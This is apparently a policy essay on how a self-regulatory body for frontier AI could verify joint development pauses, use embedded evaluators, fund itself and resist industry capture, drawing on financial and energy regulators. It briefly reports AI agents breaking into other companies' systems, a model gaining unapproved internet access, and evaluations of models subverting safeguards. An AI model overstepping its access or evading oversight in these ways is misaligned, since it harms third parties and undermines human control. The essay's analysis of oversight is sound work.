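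C, D and P are also the companies' own earnings, and they differ from one company to the next. They don't include the harm a dangerous model could do to the public or the benefits customers lose if a slowdown lasts too long, so a stable pact can still be a bad idea.

### Why rivals shouldn't do the checking

The same calculation applies to a price cartel. C is a member's profit at the agreed high price, D is its profit while it secretly undercuts the others, and P is its profit in the price war that follows. Faster detection makes the cartel more stable too.

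Publishing information about rivals can help them coordinate, even when that isn't the aim. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that makers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping that buyers would bargain harder. Prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the figures had probably helped the makers coordinate, because each could now see whether a rival was giving discounts.

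Developers that inspected each other's training runs could verify a safety pause, but they would gain a similar advantage, because they could also tell when each rival's next model would be ready and how good it was likely to be. The detailed records should therefore go to an independent checker. Rivals need to know only whether everyone has complied and, if not, whether the pause is still in force. The supervisor can learn who cheated and impose the fine.

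A checker that works for several developers could still leak information between them. The nonprofit evaluator METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a developer's unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. This works well when each assessment stands alone. But verifying a joint pause would require a few people to know what all the developers were doing, so the supervisor should be able to inspect how those people handle the information.

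### METR's access at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors with employee-like access, are the industry's closest equivalent to such a checker. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

An inspection just before release would miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A tester who sees only the finished model can't check those procedures.

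In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

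Anthropic soon used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study published in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

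Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a sensible reason, and keeping such details from rivals also makes collusion harder. But the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. A government supervisor with a legal right to the unredacted version could check that reading without revealing the details to competitors.

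METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic over the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If a threshold is that open to interpretation, the developer shouldn't decide whether it has been crossed.

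Critics doubt that METR can constrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it.

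Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Anthropic could end the arrangement just when METR discovered that Anthropic was breaking a pause. A law guaranteeing access would remove this weakness.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The program OpenAI announced on November 16 is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, each with its own subject.

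| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
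| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

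The terms of OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce include some real protections. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff take no payment from OpenAI and that an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

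But OpenAI keeps a lot of control. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they request. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that the program falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

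These assessments may be very useful for finding flaws in OpenAI's models, but none is designed to verify a pause. METR can study the largest training run in detail and still not know whether another team has started a different one. To check a pause, an evaluator would need to see how the company uses all its computing power, including what it rents. Reading internal messages and talking to any employee without the company's approval would also help, since a secret training run would involve many people.

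### Pauses that need no agreement

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, without needing an agreement or anyone to check compliance. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had also paused training that summer, after its agents broke into other companies' systems. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

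A company that pauses alone has made no promise to its rivals that it could break. If it pauses to repair its own security, it also has a clear reason to use the time well. But it decides for itself when the work is finished, and the public has little way to check. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for several months while its rivals caught up.

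Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a more demanding example, because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

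Anthropic's six-week delay may slow AI down by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training, and its other research continued. The six weeks may still have been well spent on security. But a shared body that wants to slow the whole field has to look at what developers keep doing during a pause, as well as how long it lasts.

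### Would a wait of 60 to 90 days work?

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict research more directly, because developers could not use a much stronger model to help build the next one until the wait ended. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if a developer kept it up throughout. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

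That last assumption matters because Amodei's version would cover only "significantly greater capabilities". If the law set the threshold at a 10% improvement on a set of tests, a developer could make several 9% improvements and never wait. The law should compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that two 9% improvements would exceed the threshold.

It seems feasible to check compliance with the wait. An embedded evaluator could inspect the access records to see whether anyone had used the new model. A complete ban on AI in research would be unrealistic, since Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, according to Axios, but researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

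If a developer has to wait before using a new model for its own research but can sell access in the meantime, a company not covered by the rules could buy access and use the model for its own research first. The law would have to extend the ban to customers, and the developer would have to monitor for violations. Delaying the release would be safer, but worse for customers, who would get the model later.

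The most common objection is that outsiders would overtake the developers that wait. These outsiders might be Chinese companies, developers that publish their models, or American rivals that refuse to take part. In June, Scientific American quoted someone as saying that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk has since endorsed Amodei's call, but he has not yet shown that he would accept a costly delay.

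Outsiders also make cheating more tempting. If they took enough customers to lower C from 10 to 8 in the earlier example, the patience needed with three-month detection would rise from about 0.79 to 0.87.

Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they have different lengths of delay in mind. A lead of several months might cover a 60-day wait but not a three-year pause. The agency should review the lead before it extends the wait, since Lifland's estimates suggest that even 60 to 90 days could eventually set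 the United States back by up to five months.

### A slowdown rule that is hard to abuse

A rule for a joint slowdown should leave its members as little discretion as possible. In the earlier example of five developers, one has a model that breaks into a replica of a power company's network.

The law or the supervisor should set the test and the pass mark before anyone knows whose model will fail. For example, a model could fail if it gets into the replica without human help in at least three of 20 attempts. A model that gets in 2% of the time would fail by chance in fewer than one test in 100, while one that gets in 30% of the time would fail in about 96. An independent tester should run the test at set points during training, because a developer that controlled the timing could delay it.

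One company's failure shouldn't automatically stop the other four. Otherwise a company that was far behind could train a model to be good at hacking, fail the test on purpose and make the leaders wait. The tester should instead run the same test on each rival's most capable models, and only the companies whose models fail should stop. Testing each rival also settles the argument over which models are "similar" in the Alaga-Schuett scheme, and it partly answers Felstead's concern that under a common auditor, one company's failure limits another's output.

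The pause should apply to further training, risky internal use and release of the failed models. It shouldn't apply to older models, prices or work on safeguards. A narrower rule would be harder to use as cover for a cartel, but if it stopped only release, developers could keep making the dangerous model stronger.

The tester's finding could start a ten-day hold, during which the other developers take the test. A government official would then decide whether to extend the pause to 60 days. The developers could give evidence but wouldn't vote. The official could order a pause only after a failed test. As with a blocked release, the reasons would be published and there would be a quick appeal to a court. The official should also have to explain a refusal to order a pause, since refusing could spare a favored company.

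Each developer should be able to resume as soon as the tester confirms that its safeguards work. The first company to solve the problem would then reach the market first, so the five would still compete on safety. A common restart date would remove that incentive and put their launches on the same schedule. The pause should end after 60 days unless new tests justify another decision to pause, because a pause that continues by default could protect the leading companies for years.

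Evaluators would have to check compliance throughout the pause, and the fine for cheating should still apply if they discover it after the pause has ended. The fine should be larger than what the developer gained by cheating, including the value of its head start.

The official should also be able to end the pause early if an outsider releases a model with the same ability. Criminals could then use the outsider's model, and power companies might need the five developers' models to find security flaws in their own systems. The tester should first confirm that the outsider's model can break into the network, since the five developers would have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

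## Supervising and funding the body, and signs of capture

A government supervisor can order a pause, but most of its work is reading draft rules, hearing appeals and checking budgets. How well it does this routine work largely determines whether an SRO serves the public or its members.

### Approving, ordering and rewriting rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has somewhat different powers over the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an SRO whose rules are meant to keep the electricity grid from failing.

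Suppose an AI body proposes that developers must be able to shut down a runaway model within ten minutes, and the supervisor thinks one minute is necessary. A supervisor with the SEC's powers could change the limit after asking for public comments, while one with FERC's powers would have to send the rule back and wait for a better one.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a rule | Yes, though minor rules can take effect when FINRA files them | Yes; no standard is binding without FERC's approval |
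| Order a rule on a subject | It can write one itself | Yes |
| Rewrite a rule | Yes | No |
| Hear appeals against penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Control the budget | It reviews changes in fees | It approves the whole budget every year |
| Punish members directly | Yes | Yes |

FERC can get a rule quickly by ordering one. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a rule on protecting such sites, and NERC did so in 11 weeks. But NERC's rules normally need a two-thirds vote of the industry, and in 2024 a rule that FERC had ordered on solar and wind farms repeatedly fell short. NERC's board had to adopt it through a special procedure it had never used before. An AI supervisor that could write its own rule after a deadline, as Thomas suggests, would have more leverage than FERC.

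Thomas would also limit the supervisor, to keep it from taking over the drafting for political reasons. The supervisor could edit rules only on subjects listed in the law, and it would have to take public comments and give reasons that a court could review. Another idea worth copying is in the law on NERC, which requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. An AI supervisor could likewise trust the engineers on how to test a model for hacking skills, but decide for itself whether the test would shut out start-ups.

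A supervisor's powers tend to grow. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute describes how Congress gave stock exchanges a lot of freedom in 1934 and held the SEC in reserve, a role that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared to a loaded shotgun behind the door. The exchanges' failures led Congress to expand the SEC's control in 1975. The SEC can now take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule, which is longer than the gap between some generations of AI models. A founder should write deadlines for the supervisor's decisions into the law from the start, because the supervisor will probably become more involved after the first scandal.

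### Who pays

An SRO with a budget of $300 million a year could charge its members, charge everyone who buys computing power, or ask Congress for the money. Suppose it has five large members with revenue of $40 billion each and seven small ones with $400 million each. If all twelve split the budget equally, each would owe $25 million, which is 0.06% of a large member's revenue and more than 6% of a small one's.

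Fees proportional to revenue would be fairer. A large member would pay about $59 million and a small one about $590,000. But the five large members would supply almost 99% of the budget, and the staff would know that those members' complaints mattered most. FINRA's fees also depend partly on revenue, but it has thousands of members.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. The comparison fits a developer that hires its own auditor better than it fits an SRO. Banks could switch agencies if they disliked a rating, but a developer can't switch SROs if the law makes membership and fees compulsory. Such switching would become a serious worry under the Cato article's plan, in which several private evaluators compete, and the article admits that developers might shop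 for the most lenient one.

Thomas would collect the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If American customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a charge of 0.1% would raise the $300 million. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. NERC has a similar system, in which electricity users ultimately pay according to how much they use. This kind of charge spreads the cost widely and reduces any one developer's influence.

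The charge has its own problems. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much of the world's computing power and have large stakes in AI developers, so the same few companies would fund the body. A developer that runs its own data centers would pay nothing unless the charge covered internal use. A weather service would have to pay even though it has nothing to do with dangerous AI models.

Public money avoids these problems but makes the body dependent on Congress, which can cut the budget after a well-connected developer complains. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve money from outside the industry for writing the safety specifications and let the companies pay for shared testing equipment. This split is sensible because the specifications cost little to write and companies would have particularly much to gain from influencing them. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access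 to models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

Wherever the SRO's funding comes from, the law should set the formula, and someone other than the SRO should collect the money. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, asks for much the same protection for Google's proposed body. Fines should go to the Treasury, since an SRO that keeps them has a reason to look for easy violations instead of dangerous ones.

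### The Nasdaq dealers

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), is the clearest warning. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and, under SEC supervision, policed the dealers who traded there.

A stock dealer offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s dealers usually quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers in similar stocks on the New York Stock Exchange used all the eighths.

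If dealers quote only in even eighths of a dollar, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the dealers, when the loss could have been $125.

The numbers alone didn't prove an agreement. The economist Paul Godek offered an innocent explanation in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*. Many brokers sent their orders to a favorite dealer as long as that dealer matched the best available price. Quoting a better price therefore won a dealer few new customers, so dealers had little reason to do it.

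That could explain wide spreads, but it doesn't easily explain why some narrowed in May 1994. Within a day or so of newspapers reporting the finding, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen started using odd eighths, and their spreads fell by nearly half. Brokers can hardly have changed their habits so suddenly.

The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers' convention was "not the result of natural economic forces". Traders testified that it was the "professional" way to trade, according to the appendix to the SEC report, and some had learned it from senior colleagues. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because a small group of developers could come to see a comfortable gap between launches as professional too, without anyone proposing it at a meeting.

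NASD had known about the convention for years, since 1990 according to the SEC report. The report lists the dealers' influence among NASD's deficiencies as a regulator. NASD had also failed to properly enforce a rule that dealers must trade at the prices they quote. The SEC had all the powers in the table above, but it opened its investigation only after two professors published their findings.

In August 1996 NASD accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 1996). It agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, and to fill at least half the seats on its boards with people from outside the industry. It had already moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department settled with 24 dealers, who had to let compliance staff record some of their traders' phone calls. Investors won about $1 billion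 in a private settlement with 37 firms.

Starting in January 1997, new rules required Nasdaq to display better prices from rival electronic networks (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Spreads fell by roughly another 30%. The rules probably helped investors more directly than the new board did, because they let outsiders compete with the dealers.

NASD remained unreliable after the reforms. In 2005 the SEC again criticized its oversight of Nasdaq. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. A review later commissioned by FINRA found that at least five sources had warned NASD staff between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford's investment business, a $7 billion fraud that continued until 2009. The SEC, which supervised NASD, had also missed chances to stop Stanford.

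### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's program shows what can happen without a supervisor. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt. Nash found that trade associations imposed such codes mostly in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. The public now sees AI developers in a similar way.

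In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,000 American chemical facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 companies. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. They then checked whether the program's members improved faster than other companies.

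The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved significantly more slowly than nonmembers, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

A company that expects trouble may join for that reason and would have improved slowly anyway, which complicates the study's findings. Economists later corrected for this with data up to 2001 and still estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the program. Joining seems to have done no good, and may have done some harm by relieving the pressure from regulators and neighbors.

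During the years King and Lenox studied, the association did not require outside inspections of members' plants and had never expelled a member for ignoring its codes. King and Lenox conclude in their paper's summary that self-regulation is hard to maintain "without explicit sanctions". The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a little stronger than Responsible Care was, because it provides for outside auditors. But it has no penalties either, and a developer that gets a bad audit can remain a signatory.

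### Electricity and nuclear power

NERC also started with voluntary rules. Power companies founded its predecessor in 1968 after a big blackout in the northeastern United States. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees, and an alarm system failed, so the operators didn't realize what was happening. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found at least seven violations of NERC's rules, but NERC couldn't fine anyone for them.

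Congress made such rules mandatory in 2005, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. North America had no blackout as large as the 2003 one over the next two decades. This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the rules work, because blackouts of that size are so rare. The drop in outages caused by overgrown trees is better evidence, because the new rules addressed that problem directly.

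Oversight bodies can have the power to impose binding rules and still be slow to use it, as NERC and FERC were in Texas. In 2011 a cold spell froze power plants there and led to rolling blackouts. NERC responded with voluntary advice on preparing for winter, and FERC could have ordered a binding rule but didn't. In February 2021 a worse cold spell cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. FERC approved NERC's first binding rules on winter preparation that August, ten years after the 2011 blackouts.

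The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better record than most, although no agency approves its standards. Power companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs an American reactor belongs to it. A team of experienced operators visits each plant roughly every two years and rates it from 1 to 5. INPO shares the results with all the chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's own insurer takes the ratings into account.

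INPO could be tough on powerful members. In 1987 the government shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found to have been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the company's management so severely that its president resigned and its chairman retired within months.

The average American reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was only one reason for the drop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies could earn more by keeping their reactors running. INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and government inspectors had missed.

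### Why some bodies worked better

Penalties explain much of the difference. A power company that ignores NERC can be fined. A reactor operator that ignores INPO faces higher insurance premiums, and a government agency can shut it down. Chemical companies faced no penalty for ignoring Responsible Care. An AI body could also use insurance, but insurers would first need enough data on AI accidents to set premiums. INPO's members already had decades of operating experience and their own insurer.

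NASD had adequate penalties, since it could fine or expel its members, but enforcing the rules on quotes would have reduced the profits of the dealers who influenced it. INPO's members, by contrast, benefited from each other's safety, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Most also had local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers.

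AI developers resemble both groups. A catastrophe caused by one model could lead governments to restrict the others, so every developer has a stake in its rivals' safety. But developers also compete for the same customers, as the Nasdaq dealers did, and would all profit from competing less. An AI body might therefore be fairly good at preventing models from escaping test environments but poor at noticing when its own testing schedule keeps prices high. The supervisor should do its own analysis of competition instead of leaving it to the members.

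It also helps if outsiders can see the results. Anyone could count blackouts, and two professors could study Nasdaq's quotes without needing permission, but the public can't easily see whether a developer's secret tests are getting better.

### Incumbents, small numbers and politics

Critics of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI worry that it would protect the companies already ahead. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that an SRO could be part of the system but warns against entrenching a few incumbents and their investors. David Sacks objects to any regulator and calls the idea "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses.

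Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But the comparison is weak, because a restaurant is much cheaper to open than a frontier AI company. Exemptions for small developers are a better reply, and Amodei points out that Anthropic has often supported them. However, they protect a start-up only until it is big enough to threaten the incumbents, so a start-up that crosses the threshold should get help with the fixed costs of testing, for example through shared test equipment.

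Another objection is that a handful of members can't police one another. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026), Joseph Hoefer accepts that such a small group raises the risk of capture. Hoefer still supports an AI version of FINRA, but wants federal review that is more than nominal and a law that expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

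Hundreds of Nasdaq dealers kept up their convention for years, so a large membership is less protection than it seems. Thomas argues that rivalry can help even in a small group. Each rule costs some developers more than others, and a developer that finds a rule cheap to follow will want the body to enforce it on its competitors. Rivalry helps only when the developers' interests differ. If all five large developers would save money by weakening the same test, none of them has a reason to complain. The staff therefore need the power to open a case without a member's complaint and, as Thomas suggests, the supervisor should be able to punish the SRO for ignoring violations.

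The president's control over the supervisor is harder to deal with. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, every proposed AI regulator would answer to an official whom the president can fire. Thomas agrees and would instead choose a supervisor for its expertise. The SEC and the Treasury lack technical knowledge, and a new agency could take years to set up. Thomas prefers to turn part of CAISI into the supervisor and keep it in the Commerce Department.

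Gadinis would do without such a supervisor and model the body on the board that writes international accounting standards. That board began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies. In 2001 the board's members became full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation they didn't control paid their salaries. Since 2009, securities regulators from several jurisdictions have been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

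This would make the standards harder for a president to control. But accounting standards matter because governments punish companies that break them, so someone would still have to enforce the AI standards. Independent boards can also give in to pressure. In April 2009 the American accounting board relaxed its rules on valuing banks' assets, three weeks after members of Congress had threatened to intervene.

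The administration hasn't settled on a design of its own. It circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order could have started a voluntary body, but only Congress can make membership compulsory.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress can't simply hand government power to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for smaller competitors. Four years later it upheld a new version, in which producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that courts have drawn a principle from these cases that a private body may help regulate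 an industry if it works under an agency with real authority over it.

In 2025, the Supreme Court applied the principle generously to a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy. The Court found it sufficient that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An AI body's rules would therefore probably be constitutional if the supervisor had to approve each one. But the supervisor could approve everything without reading it and still satisfy the Constitution, so the legal test does little to protect the public from capture.

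Letting a private body enforce rules is legally riskier. In 2020, Congress let a private authority police doping and safety in horse racing under the FTC's oversight. The authority can investigate people, fine them and take them to court without asking the FTC first. In June, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, held that this gives a private body too much power. It had ruled the same way before, and it concluded that the 2025 decision didn't change the answer (opinion on FindLaw).

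Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, disagreed in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It upheld the law because the FTC can review every penalty and could write rules that require its permission in advance. The government is also defending the law, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes the authority as merely assisting the FTC. As of September, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear the dispute.

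FINRA has done better in court, with one exception. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington stopped it from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a closed business can't recover if it wins later, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. FINRA changed its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that a district judge dismissed the firm's broader lawsuit in April 2026, but that the claim that firms facing penalties deserve a jury trial can still be appealed.

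An AI body might avoid the same problem by adopting a procedure like NERC's. NERC must notify FERC of a penalty at least 31 days before the penalty takes effect, and FERC can review it. If an AI developer had to stop using a dangerous model at once, the supervisor could issue that order itself.

The most serious threat comes from the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, with the Senate's consent, to appoint people who hold significant federal power, though Congress can allow simpler methods for lower-ranking officers. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA violates the clause and that an AI version would too. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, makes the same argument about private bodies with government power in general. The judge in the Alpine case rejected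 this argument because FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

A racing company has asked the Supreme Court to apply the clause to the horse racing authority. In September the docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report estimated a 28% chance that the Court would hear the case, about seven times the usual rate. The authority's founders incorporated it only weeks before Congress gave it power, whereas FINRA's predecessor was a real association of brokers. A new AI body with duties set by Congress would resemble the racing authority more than FINRA's predecessor.

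If the challengers won, Thomas's design would lose its main advantage. The president would appoint the independent governors and could probably remove them too, so they would be no more independent than the supervisor. A founder can lower the risk by giving the body fewer coercive powers. It could draft rules, test models and recommend penalties, while the agency adopted the rules and imposed the penalties. The Cato article divides the powers in much the same way. The law should also transfer the body's duties to the agency if a court strikes down part of the arrangement. Otherwise, dangerous models could go untested during years of litigation.

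This solution is slower, because each additional approval brings back some of the delay that a private body was supposed to avoid. Routine changes to a test could still be fast if the law gave the supervisor, say, 14 days to decide. Treating the supervisor's silence as approval would be risky, since the Supreme Court relied on the agency's consent.

### Five signs an auditor could measure

An auditor can rarely prove capture, because a bad rule may be an honest mistake, but some patterns deserve a closer look. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, already reviews the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years and could do the same for an AI body. The office would need data on costs, drafts, penalties, departures and launch dates. The body should publish as much of this data as it safely can, because outsiders may also spot patterns, as they did in Nasdaq's quotes.

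Suppose the auditor examines three years of records from the invented body with five large and seven small members.

| Sign | What the auditor finds | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Large members spend $120 million a year each, or 0.3%; small ones spend $12 million, or 3% | A thorough test costs about the same for any dangerous model |
| Industry drafts adopted unchanged | 12 of 16 drafts by members' staff; 1 of 4 drafts by others | Members' engineers write better drafts |
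| Penalties by size of member | Fines for 6 of 30 violations by large members and 12 of 20 by small ones | Small members commit worse violations or don't fix them |
| Staff moves to members | 18 of the 40 technical staff who left | Few other employers need their skills |
| Simultaneous delays without a failed test | Four large members postpone launches in the same month | All four have run into the same problem |

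The difference in costs between small and large members is the weakest sign of capture. The test costs small members ten times as much relative to their revenue, but almost any serious test would create a gap like this. The auditor should ask whether a cheaper test would find the same dangers. If it would, and the engineers who drafted the rule came from companies that already used the expensive test, the rule looks much more suspicious.

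The drafts are also too few to be strong evidence. If authorship made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The auditor should read the drafts and check whom they burden. A rule that the large members wrote and that mainly restricts the large members is no sign of capture, even if the board adopted it unchanged. Members could also improve this figure by letting the board make trivial edits.

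The gap in penalties is much harder to dismiss as chance. Large members were fined for 20% of their violations and small ones for 60%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The auditor should compare the penalties for violations that broke the same rule and had similar consequences. If two developers both left a dangerous model unguarded for a week, and only the small one was fined, the staff should have to explain why. Government agencies can show the same bias. An earlier study of the SEC by Gadinis found that the agency tended to treat large brokerage firms and their employees more leniently than small firms and theirs.

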